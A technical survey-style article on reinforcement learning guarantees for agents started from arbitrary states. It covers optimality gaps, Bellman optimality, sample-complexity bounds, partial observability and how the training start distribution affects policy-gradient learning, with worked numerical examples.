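# Agents that perform well from any start state: how they are built and what can be guaranteed

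## The task and three meanings of performing well from any start state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It learns over many attempts, called episodes, each of which begins in some start state, such as a robot arm's posture or a car's position on a road. Researchers have often started every episode in the same state, or nearly the same, and tested the agent from there too. In use, agents seldom start from the same state every time. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, give the example of a self-driving system that may have to take over from a human mid-journey, with the car in whatever state the human left it. They argue that an agent that has mastered a task should reach its goal from any state where success is still possible. "Performing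 well from any start state" can mean three things, which differ considerably in strength.

### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward that the agent receives at each step. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

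"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If old batteries drained faster than new ones, the state would have to include the battery's age as well as its charge.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action or to probabilities of actions. "Search on a high charge, recharge on a low one" is a policy for the can collector. Later rewards usually count for less, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π from a state s, written V^π(s), is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts in s and follows π. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, gives a navigation example in which the agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing before, so a policy that needs d steps from some location has value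 γ^d there. If γ is 0.9, a location ten steps away is worth about 0.35 and one twenty steps away about 0.12.

An episode begins in a start state. The start-state distribution, ρ, gives the probability of each start state during evaluation. If the can-collecting robot starts with a high charge on 90% of days and a low charge on 10%, the value of its policy under ρ is 0.9 times its value from "high" plus 0.1 times its value from "low". Training episodes may use a different start-state distribution, μ. For example, a laboratory that charges the robot every night would train it only from "high".

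Goals enter the model as rewards. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that all we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. A narrower kind of goal is to reach a set of states. If the agent earns 1 on first arriving in the set and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the value of a policy is its probability of success. This makes guarantees easier to reason about, but it doesn't reward speed, since a slow escape from a maze earns as much as a quick one. Designers of maze tasks often use a penalty of 1 for every step before the exit, which favours faster escapes.

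Once the laws of the environment are fixed, a start state and a goal together settle what the agent has to do. The start state determines which futures are open, and the goal determines which of them are good. Move either one in a maze and the right first turn may change. (Where the goal varies from episode to episode, the policy also needs a description of it as input.)

### Writing the level into the start state

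Much of the relevant research is about new levels, layouts or physics, which can be treated as new start states by including them in the state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with the contextual Markov decision process, which splits each state into two parts, (s′, c). The first part, s′, changes as the agent acts. The second, the context c, is drawn at random once at the beginning of the episode and stays fixed until the end. The start-state distribution is then p(c)·p(s′|c), which corresponds to drawing a level first and then a position in it.

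In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, the context c is the random seed that determines the level. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 seeds and tests it on the full distribution of seeds. On this reading, the agent trains in one very large environment from start states that cover 200 values of c, and is tested from start states that mostly have other values.

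Physical constants can be treated the same way. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) treats friction, elasticity and mass as contexts. A puck moves differently on ice than on carpet, but one rule with position, velocity and friction as inputs describes both. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) adds obstacle positions and layout geometry to the list. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, even use "task" and "starting state" interchangeably. Their example is a grid of four rooms in which the start state records the positions of the doorways, goal and agent, and the direction the agent faces.

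This is straightforward only if the agent can observe the context. When friction is hidden, an icy start and a dry one look identical, and the policy has to infer which it is in from the results of its first few moves. Kirk and colleagues give the example of robots trained in simulation, where the designer knows the context but the deployed robot can't observe it. The rewriting also doesn't make an unfamiliar level any easier. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove a guarantee about learning from this structure alone, because one can always construct contexts for which the training levels are no help.

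The start state can also include the environment's randomness. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) attaches to each start state an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the environment uses the next number on the list to decide each random transition. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the environment moves to the first when the number is at most 1/3 and to the second otherwise. All transitions then become deterministic, and every policy keeps its value as long as it cannot see the list. Kirk and colleagues leave this randomness out of the start state because nobody controls it in the real world. Including it makes a guarantee for every start state far more demanding, since the guarantee must then hold even for the unluckiest lists.

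### Reachable states and controllable states

Because the context never changes during an episode, no sequence of actions leads from one level into another. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from the training start states has a non-zero probability of leading to it. In their four-rooms environment, the agent can reach a new position when the layout and goal are familiar from training, but it cannot reach a state whose doorway arrangement was absent from training, however long it explores.

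Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly stricter criterion for reachability, a probability above some small threshold, and further divide the reachable states by whether the agent's own policy visits them.

A controllable state, in the sense of Lan and colleagues, is one from which at least one policy still achieves a high return. Formally, the state must lie on some high-scoring run with enough steps left to play. This test is a little lenient where chance plays a large part, since one lucky run is enough for a state to pass. A reachable state may not be controllable. For example, a walking robot can easily reach a position from which it is bound to fall. A state can also be controllable but never occur in normal play. An example from Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man in which the player fills in the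 segments of a track, is a fresh board with one segment already filled, which is if anything closer to completion than the ordinary opening.

### The gap

Raw reward is a poor measure of performance across start states, because no agent can succeed from some of them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a second program that designs mazes solely to minimise the agent's reward. It walls off the goal, so every policy scores zero and the score can't distinguish good agents from bad ones. Witty and colleagues similarly object that total reward depends on how hard the state is as well as how good the agent is.

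The remedy is to compare the policy with the best possible one. Write V⋆(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The gap is then

gap(s) = V⋆(s) − V^π(s).

It is zero in the walled-off maze and large where the agent fails but another policy would have succeeded. Sutton and Barto's golf example includes an extreme case. Each stroke gives a reward of −1, and a player who uses only the putter never gets out of a sand trap, so the value of that policy from the sand is minus infinity, although another club would get the ball out. In a fully observed environment, a single policy can match V⋆ from every state, even though V⋆ takes the best policy for each state separately.

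In practice V⋆ is rarely known. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent in the same mazes and estimate the gap as the difference between the two agents' scores, which they call regret. Witty and colleagues train benchmark agents specifically for each test condition. With either method, a mediocre reference agent makes the gap look smaller than it is. This gap also differs from the generalisation gap, which is performance on the training start states minus performance on new ones. A random policy performs badly but has a generalisation gap of about zero, as Kirk and colleagues note.

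### Three guarantees

An average guarantee bounds the gap averaged over ρ. This matches how the field usually scores agents. Ng and Jordan, like Kirk and colleagues, define a policy's performance as an expectation over the start-state or context distribution.

Under a high-probability guarantee, a start state drawn from ρ has a gap above t with probability at most δ. V^π(s) already averages over randomness within an episode, so δ covers only the draw of the start state. Learning theorists also use "with high probability" to refer to randomness in the training sample. For example, Ng and Jordan prove that their estimates are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. Their δ bounds the chance of sampling unrepresentative start states, and the quantities they estimate are averages.

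An every-state guarantee bounds the gap from each state in a set, however rare the state. Witty and colleagues define good generalisation as keeping the gap below a threshold for every state in the set, and they also require the agent's own value estimates to be accurate. Minimising the largest gap has a similar aim but can leave avoidable losses in other states. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stall once the worst levels allow no further improvement, even though the agent could still do better on others.

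An every-state bound that covers every start state ρ can produce implies the other two guarantees. If no gap can exceed G, a high-probability guarantee also implies that the average gap is at most t + δG.

The other direction takes Markov's inequality. Suppose the average gap is ε. Then

ε = Σ ρ(s)·gap(s) ≥ Σ over states with gap(s) > t of ρ(s)·gap(s) ≥ t · P(gap > t).

The first inequality drops the states with small gaps, which can only lower the sum because no gap is negative. The second replaces each remaining gap with t, which is smaller. Dividing by t shows that the gap exceeds t on at most a fraction ε/t of draws. Keeping only one state in the sum shows that a state drawn with probability p has a gap of at most ε/p.

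Both results depend on comparing the agent with the best possible policy. If the reference agent is imperfect, some differences may be negative, and a surplus at easy starts can then cancel out failures at hard ones.

Now take a floor of 100 cells, each equally likely as the start, with success or failure as the only outcomes. The best policy succeeds from all of them. A learned policy succeeds from 98 and always fails from the other two. Its gap is 1 in two cells and 0 in the rest, so the average gap is 0.02. By Markov's inequality a gap above 0.5 occurs on at most 0.02/0.5, or 4%, of draws. The true figure is 2%, but the average alone cannot reveal that, because quite different policies share it:

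| Learned policy | Average gap | Share of cells with a gap of at least 0.5 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails from two cells | 0.02 | 2% | 1 |
| Fails half the time from four cells | 0.02 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Fails 2% of the time from every cell | 0.02 | 0% | 0.02 |

For any single cell the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2, from which we learn nothing, because two probabilities of success can't differ by more than 1. To lower the bound for each cell to 0.5, the average gap would have to fall to 0.005, or to 0.0000005 with a million equally likely start states.

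Uneven distributions make this worse for rare states. If the two bad cells each came up once in a million draws, the average gap would be two in a million, but an agent that started in one of them would still fail every time. If the level is part of the start state, nearly every level is similarly rare, because a generator with billions of seeds gives each one a tiny share of ρ. An exact friction coefficient drawn from a continuous range has probability zero, so the bound ε/p is undefined.

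## When one policy is best from every start state

When the environment has finitely many states and actions, the agent observes the full state, and later rewards count for less, one fixed policy achieves V⋆(s) from every state s. This policy needs neither randomness nor memory, so it is a table with one action for each state. If episodes have a fixed length, the state must include the number of steps left. Much of the field takes this theorem for granted, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) rightly calls it famous.

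### Why start states don't compete

Suppose one policy for a household robot does better from the kitchen and another does better from the hallway. We can combine them into a third policy that, in each state, takes the action of whichever policy has the higher value there. This policy does at least as well as both from every state. It may switch between them during an episode, but only to a policy whose value from that point on is at least as high. A finite environment has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so combining them all gives one that no other such policy beats from any state.

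This works because choosing an action in one state never restricts the choice in another. The Bellman equation turns the idea into a calculation, and covers policies that use randomness or memory as well:

V⋆(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) ].

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The best value of a state is the highest sum of expected immediate reward and expected discounted future value that any action gives.

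To prove the theorem, we treat the right-hand side as an operation that turns any table of values into a new one. If two tables differ by at most d in every state, the two brackets for each action differ by at most γd, because averaging over next states can't enlarge a difference and discounting shrinks it by a factor of γ. The two maxima therefore also differ by at most γd. This makes the operation a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together by a fixed factor. Repeating it converges to the same table from any starting table, and that table, V̄, is the only one that satisfies the equation.

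It remains to show that V̄ is V⋆ and that a single policy attains it. Let π take, in each state, an action that achieves the maximum. If the agent starts in s, follows π for k steps and then receives V̄ of the state it has reached, its expected discounted total is exactly V̄(s). As k grows, discounting shrinks the final term to zero, so the value of π from s is V̄(s). Any other policy, including one that uses memory or randomises, can at best match the maximum at each step, so the same total is at most V̄(s) for every k, and the policy's value is too. Therefore V̄ is V⋆, and π attains it from every state.

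This proof doesn't use the start-state distribution ρ, so π is best under every ρ. But a policy that is best under one ρ may not be best from every start state. For example, if every episode starts in the east wing of a building and the best route never enters the west wing, a policy can be optimal under that ρ and still be useless in the west wing.

### Value iteration

The contraction also gives an algorithm, value iteration, which starts with any table of values and applies the equation repeatedly. For example, suppose that when the can-collecting robot has a high charge, searching always brings in two cans and leaves the battery low half the time, while waiting brings in one can and doesn't change the charge. On a low charge, searching brings in two cans half the time and otherwise ends in a rescue, which has a reward of −3 and leaves the battery full. Recharging earns nothing. With γ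 = 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the sweeps produce the following values.

| Sweep | Value on high | Value on low | Best action on low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Wait |
| 2 | 3.35 | 1.90 | Wait |
| 3 | 4.36 | 3.02 | Recharge |
| Limit | 13.79 | 12.41 | Recharge |

When the charge is high, searching is the best action throughout. By the third sweep the robot has the optimal policy, although its value estimates are still less than a third of their final size.

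If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the values start at zero, the error after k sweeps is at most γ^k/(1−γ). This bound falls to 0.1 after 44 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and after 688 when γ is 0.99.

### Acting on approximate values

In practice the agent usually has only an approximation of V⋆. Suppose the approximation is off by at most ε in every state, and the agent acts greedily, which means that it takes whichever action looks best according to the approximate values. The greedy action can look too good by γε and the truly best action can look too bad by γε, so a single choice loses at most 2γε. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, show that a loss of at most β at each step adds up to at most β + γβ + γ²β + … = β/(1−γ). The gap from every state is therefore at most

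2γε/(1−γ).

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derived a bound of this kind, building on an earlier one by Bertsekas. It means that tiny errors in the values can't make the policy arbitrarily bad, but the bound is still a large multiple of ε when the agent looks far ahead (γ close to 1). With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and 19.8 for γ = 0.99.

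The loss can be that large. Suppose an agent in a waiting room can leave without penalty, after which nothing more happens, or stay at a penalty of 2γε per step. Both states have a true value of zero. If the approximation overestimates the waiting room's value by ε and underestimates the outside's by ε, staying and leaving both appear to be worth −γε. An agent that always breaks the tie by staying loses 2γε/(1−γ) in total.

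The bound applies only if ε holds in every state, so it does not cover an approximation that is accurate on average but poor in a few states.

### What the guarantee costs in samples

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. Suppose instead that it has a simulator, which theorists call a generative model, that lets it try any action from any state and see a random next state. Most learners can't choose their states so freely, so their problem is harder. The simplest method is to try every action N times in every state, count how often each next state comes up, and solve the estimated model as if it were the real one.

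With rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of at most ε from every state takes about

|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ covers misleading samples from the simulator and exempts no start state.

A simple case shows where the cube of 1−γ comes from. Suppose a state pays 1 per step, and the agent stays there with probability p and otherwise drops into a state that pays nothing. The value of the paying state is 1/(1−γp). If p is close to γ, an error of Δ in p changes this value by roughly Δ/(4(1−γ)²), because the error matters again at every step. To know the value to within ε, the agent therefore has to know p to within about 4(1−γ)²ε. The standard error of p after n samples is about √((1−γ)/n). Setting this error equal to 4(1−γ)²ε gives n ≈ 1/(16(1−γ)³ε²), and the agent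 may need this many samples for every combination of state and action.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) used states that tend to repeat in this way to argue that no method can do better. They also showed that value iteration on the estimated model needs only the cube to estimate values, where earlier analyses had given a fourth power. The improvement came from tracking how much the total reward varies over a whole run. That variation is limited, so the individual steps can't all be highly unpredictable.

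Accurate values don't guarantee an equally good policy, because of the greedy loss above. Its extra factor of 1/(1−γ) gets squared in the number of samples needed, which then grows with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by directly analysing the policy that is best in the estimated model, for ε up to 1/√(1−γ). The method works with far too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. A model with a million states has up to a trillion of these per action, while the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of states. The agent only needs a good estimate of the average value of the next state, which it can get without seeing most of the possible next states.

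*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to every meaningful level of accuracy. One of its two methods adds small random amounts to the rewards to separate policies that would otherwise nearly tie. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) proved that the original method works without these additions.

Zurek and Chen also report gaps in the long-cited proof of the lower bound, which Azar and colleagues gave in a longer version of their paper in 2013. The formula still holds, but it now relies on other proofs. Zurek and Chen prove a replacement for methods that fix the number of samples in advance. For methods that decide where to sample as they go, they cite a lower bound by Feng and colleagues that has the same cubed term and differs only in its logarithm.

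To see what it means in numbers, take the floor of 100 cells again, with four moves in each cell, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Values can be as high as 10, so we are asking for a gap of at most 1% of the maximum. Zurek and Chen's upper bound is

|S||A| · 37² · ln(16|S||A|/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²).

The logarithm is about 11.8, which gives 1.6 billion samples for each combination of cell and move, or 640 billion altogether. The lower bound for the same case is only about 4,000 samples in total. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but they differ by a factor of more than 100 million because of their constants. The theory is therefore useful for predicting how the number of samples scales, but not for estimating how many to collect.

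Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000, or by only 10 if ε grows in proportion to the range of values. Once the agent samples everywhere, covering all the states at once instead of one chosen in advance adds only a logarithmic factor. A guarantee that the gap averages 0.1 over the 100 cells would be weaker, because it would still allow total failure from one of them.

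The weak point is the factor |S|, because this method needs fresh samples for every state, and |S| can be in the billions when the state includes the level.

Zurek and Chen also study agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless run. In a communicating environment, where every state can be reached from every other, the best average is the same from all start states because the agent can always travel to wherever the rewards are. Learning then takes about |S||A|D/ε² samples, where D is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. However, this is a weaker sense of doing well from every state, because a long journey with low rewards at the start doesn't affect the long-run average.

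### Planning afresh from each state

Kearns and colleagues get rid of |S| by never computing a whole policy. Their method, sparse sampling, works out one action at a time from whatever state the agent is in:

1. From the current state, try each action C times in the simulator.
2. Do the same from each of the resulting states, and continue to a depth of H steps.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero and work back up. For each action, average the C sampled values, discount the average and add the reward. Keep the highest result as the value of the state.
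4. Take the action that looks best at the top, observe the real next state, and start again from there.

C can be small compared with the number of possible next states because the number of random samples needed for an accurate average doesn't depend on how many states they are drawn from. The depth can be limited because discounting makes distant rewards add very little to the total. Kearns and colleagues prove that the gap is at most ε from all states simultaneously, and that the computation per decision doesn't depend on the number of states, even if it is infinite. An agent that plans like this doesn't need to have seen its start state before, provided that its simulator is correct there.

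Each decision takes about (|A|C)^H simulator calls, which is exponential in the depth H. For four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the paper's formulas give a depth of 101 and a C of about 9 trillion, so the number of calls has more than 1,300 digits. This would be absurd for the floor of 100 cells. Sampling less at greater depths reduces the number of calls to its square root, and merging repeated states keeps the tree small if only a few states are reachable from the current one.

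But no method can avoid making exponentially many calls in general. Kearns and colleagues show this with a tree that branches in two at each step and has a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. The planner can find the reward only by trying leaves until it reaches the right one, which takes on the order of 2^H calls. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, H is about 22, which means around 4 million calls. Raising γ to 0.99 makes H about 229, and 2^229 calls are infeasible.

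A weighted sum of a modest number of state features may approximate the values well and still be practically impossible to find. Suppose the same tree has depth 50, and give each node a random list of 14,000 features, each either plus or minus 1/√14,000. These lists can be chosen so that the inner product of any two on the same level is between −0.1 and 0.1. Now use the features of the rewarded leaf as the weights. The weighted sum is exactly 1 at that leaf and within 0.1 of zero at all the others. On each higher level, the features of the node that leads to the reward work as weights in the same way. So the values are always close to linear in the features. But the features are the same wherever the reward is, so they don't help the planner find it, and it still has to try half of the 2^50 leaves on average.

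### When the available policies are too limited

The theorem assumes that the agent can choose its action in each state independently. Many practical policies can't do this, because the same few parameters determine the action in every state.

For example, suppose a robot enters a hall at one of three positions in a row and has one chance to turn towards the exit. The exit is to the left from positions 1 and 3 and to the right from position 2. The robot turns left at positions below a threshold and right at the others, and this threshold is its policy's only parameter. "Always left" fails only at position 2, and "left, right, right" fails only at position 3. Using the second policy at position 2 and the first elsewhere would be correct from every position, but no threshold produces that combination.

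The best policy now depends on the start-state distribution. If the robot starts at the three positions 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, "left, right, right" is best and succeeds in 75% of episodes. If the last two percentages are swapped, "always left" is best. The average and every-state criteria can also favor different policies. With the original percentages, tossing a coin between the two policies at the start of each episode lowers the success rate to 70% but reduces the largest gap from 1 to 0.5. This trade-off never occurs in the setting of the theorem, because one policy is best by both criteria.

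Limiting the class of policies also changes how many samples learning requires. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* proves that finding a policy within ε of the best in a class takes at least on the order of 𝔠/ε² samples, even with a simulator. The quantity 𝔠 measures how many different state-action pairs the policies in the class can collectively reach at a single step.

The proof in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these combinations as slot machines. The learner has to find the best of 𝔠 machines, and each pull gives information about only one. Learning a small class can therefore take much less data than learning a full table, but the best member of the class may still fail from some start states.

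### When the agent can't see the whole state

Hidden information has a similar effect, because it forces the agent to treat different states alike. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) gives an example with two states, X and Y, that look identical to the agent. In X, action A earns R and takes the agent to Y. In Y, action B earns R and takes it back to X. The wrong action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

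| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −8 | −10 |
| Always B | −10 | −8 |
| A or B at random, equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, beginning with A | 10 | 8 |
| Best policy that sees the state | 10 | 10 |

Without memory or randomness, the agent soon gets stuck repeating the wrong action, and the best policy depends on whether it starts in X or Y. Choosing at random does much better, although randomness never beats the best deterministic policy when the agent sees the full state. Remembering the last action is better still, because an agent that alternates actions makes at most one mistake, whichever state it starts in. The losses are proportional to R, so Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can make them arbitrarily large.

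Littman proved that even finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds one. The same paper notes that policies without memory often do fairly well in practice.

Memory doesn't help if the agent has to act before it has learned anything. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two states again look the same, but action A earns 100 in one and loses 100 in the other, while B does the reverse. The agent chooses only once, so it can improve its result from one state only by worsening its result from the other, and the best choice on average depends on which state is more common. Singh and colleagues recommend judging such agents by their long-run average reward instead. That removes the dependence on the start state, but only in environments where the agent keeps returning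 to every state whatever it does.

The same problem arises between levels. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes that benchmark designers should ensure that a single policy is optimal on all training and test levels. Benchmarks that vary a simulated robot's gravity or friction often violate this principle, because the positions and velocities of the robot's joints at a single moment don't reveal these values.

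Suppose a robot has to jump over a ditch on levels where gravity is either strong or weak. It needs a hard push under strong gravity, but the same push makes it overshoot under weak gravity. The levels look the same before the jump. If gravity is strong on 75% of them, a policy that sees only the current snapshot does best on average by always pushing hard, and it fails on every level with weak gravity. More training can't fix this, because the snapshot doesn't show how strong gravity is.

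As with hidden friction, a policy that remembers its first moves can infer the missing constant from their results. A small test hop would be enough here. The same paper reports that Peng and colleagues trained a network with memory under varying physics and found that it had learned to encode the physical constants in its internal state.

Some hidden differences between levels are harmless. If a random seed determines only where the agent starts, and the agent can see where that is, then all the seeds share one environment. The original theorem applies, so the best policy for that environment is also best for each seed.

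Memory doesn't fully remove the competition between start states either. Suppose clearing the ditch earns a reward of 1 and the test hop reduces it by 0.01. A robot that always tests first earns 0.99 on every level. If gravity is weak on only one level in a thousand, a robot that skips the test and pushes hard fails whenever gravity is weak but still earns 0.999 on average, so it does better under ρ.

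## Why learning depends on where training episodes begin

A learner may never find the policy that is best from every state, even when it sees the full state and can freely choose its action in each one. Most learners run their current policy, measure the reward it collects and adjust it. They learn little about states that this policy rarely visits, so progress can stall if the reward lies beyond those states.

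### A corridor of 20 steps

Suppose a corridor has 21 cells, numbered 0 to 20. In cells 0 to 19, one move takes the agent forward a cell and the other sends it back to cell 0. Once the agent reaches cell 20, it stays there and earns 1 per step. Going forward is always the best move, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an agent that does so from cell 0 earns a discounted return of 7.2.

If every training episode starts in cell 0, an agent that moves at random needs 20 correct moves in a row to find the reward. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If a wrong move sent the agent back only one cell, random moves would reach the end in 420 steps on average. But *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a corridor where two of the three actions lead one cell back. Random moves then take 3(2^n − n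 − 1) steps on average for n cells, which is 6.3 million steps for 21 cells and more than 10^15 for 50.

If training episodes instead start in a cell chosen uniformly from the 21, one episode in 21 begins at the far end and another begins one step short of it, so even an agent that moves at random soon sees the reward. The agent first learns the right move in cell 19. That makes cell 19 worth reaching, so the agent can learn the right move in cell 18, and so on back to cell 0.

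The stall persists even when measurement is exact. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the policy's value fastest. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, one of which leads towards the reward. If the policy picks that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, then for long chains the size of the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000 that is less than 10^−119, even though the policy's value is at least 125 below the best possible.

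Learning in one state can also slow learning in another. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford, the agent initially spends 80% of its time in state i and 20% in state j. A gradient method makes it stay in i more often, so it visits j less and learns less there. The share of time it spends in j falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward barely changes for a very long time.

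### The performance difference lemma

To see how much the training starts matter in general, we need to compare two policies. The advantage A^π(s,a) is the change in value when the agent takes action a in state s before following π, instead of following π from s. The visitation distribution d(s; π, ρ) measures how often π visits s when episodes start from ρ. A visit after t steps is weighted by γ^t, and multiplying by 1−γ makes the total over all states equal to 1.

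Write V^π(ρ) for the average of V^π(s) over ρ. For any two policies π and π′, the performance difference lemma states that

V^π′(ρ) − V^π(ρ) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ d(s; π′, ρ) · π′(a|s) · A^π(s,a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

The proof uses an agent that follows π′ for k steps and then switches to π. Following π′ for one more step changes the agent's expected total by γ^k times the average advantage of the action that π′ takes at that step. The agent follows π throughout when k = 0 and approaches following π′ throughout as k grows, so these changes add up to the difference between the two policies' expected totals. Grouping the changes by state gives the lemma.

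The formula uses the advantages of the old policy π, but the weights depend on how often the new policy π′ visits each state. A learner that runs π visits the states in different proportions and may rarely reach those with the largest advantages.

### From the lemma to a bound

Let π′ be the best policy π⋆, so that the left-hand side is the average gap of π under ρ. Let m(s) be the largest advantage of any action in state s. It is never negative, because the actions that π itself takes have an average advantage of zero. Replacing the advantages of π⋆'s actions with m(s) can only raise the sum, so

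average gap ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σ d(s; π⋆, ρ) · m(s).

The learner runs π from the training start distribution μ, so it sees states in the proportions d(s; π, μ). We multiply and divide by these, and take the largest ratio out of the sum:

average gap ≤ 1/(1−γ) · max over s of [d(s; π⋆, ρ) / d(s; π, μ)] · M,

where M = Σ d(s; π, μ) · m(s) is the improvement still available, averaged over the states that the current policy visits in training.

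The first step of each episode already contributes (1−γ)μ(s) to the visits to s. So d(s; π, μ) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), whatever π does afterwards, and

average gap ≤ 1/(1−γ)² · max over s of [d(s; π⋆, ρ) / μ(s)] · M.

This is Kakade and Langford's bound. Agarwal and colleagues derive it for gradient methods by expressing M in terms of the gradient.

M is the part a learner can measure and reduce. Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, searches for a policy whose actions have large advantages on average and mixes a small share of it into the current one. Switching completely could lose value, because the new policy may be worse in some states. If we rescale values to lie between 0 and 1, and each search comes within ε of the largest improvement available, the method very probably stops after at most 72/ε² searches with M below 2ε. Neither figure depends on μ or the number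 of states, but the size of the gap that remains once M is small does depend on μ.

Learning depends on where training episodes begin through the mismatch ratio, which is how often the best policy visits a state, d(s; π⋆, ρ), divided by how often training starts there, μ(s). The largest ratio across states is 1 if μ matches the best policy's visitation distribution, and greater otherwise. For ordinary gradient steps on a table of action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of steps grows with the square of this largest ratio.

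One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the lemma, because small losses at each step add up over the run. The other accounts for the case where the policy starts in a useful state, leaves at once and never returns. Only a fraction 1−γ of its discounted visits from that start are then to that state.

For an agent that moves at random in the corridor, with ρ always starting in cell 0, the quantities are:

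| Training starts | Largest ratio to μ | Largest ratio to the agent's own visits | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cell 0 | Infinite | About 100,000 | 0.00007 |
| Uniform over 21 cells | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.08 |

The best policy spends 36% of its discounted time in cell 20. Uniform training starts there 1/21 of the time, so the ratio between the two is 7.5. When training always starts in cell 0, μ is zero in every other cell and the ratio is infinite. M is then tiny even though the gap is 7.2, nearly the whole value of the best policy, so a learner that took a small M as a sign of success would stop at this point.

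Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on a simulated task of arranging objects on a table. They trained one agent from the usual start states and another from states that an optimal policy visits, then evaluated both from the usual start states. The second agent learned faster and ultimately performed nearly 18% better. This is a single task, but it shows that training from the start states used in evaluation isn't always best, even for performance from those states.

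The bound also applies to every start state, because ρ can put all its weight on any one state. If μ is uniform over N states, the ratio can't exceed N wherever the agent starts. In the corridor, the gap from every cell is therefore at most 400 · 21 · M, or 8,400M, so an M below about 0.00001 keeps the gap below 0.1 everywhere. With uniform starts over billions of states, the bound would be too large to be useful.

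### Where the bound stops helping

When the ratio is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing, but learning can still succeed. As Agarwal and colleagues note, algorithms designed for exploration solve their chain with a moderate number of samples from a single start state. These algorithms track which states and actions they have tried and seek out the less familiar ones. They don't help with levels that never occur in training, because exploration can't reach those. Natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient, also avoids dependence on the ratio if it has exact advantages, because its update in each state depends on the advantages there and not on how often the policy visits that state. In practice it has to estimate the advantages from samples, so it matters again which states the policy visits.

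Choosing a good start distribution μ is difficult because the ratio depends on where the best policy goes, and the learner doesn't know that policy. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of which states the best policy tends to visit. Algorithms that choose training starts as they go try to do without this knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues show that if every policy's values are a weighted sum of the same d known features, a start distribution based only on those features is enough for efficient learning.

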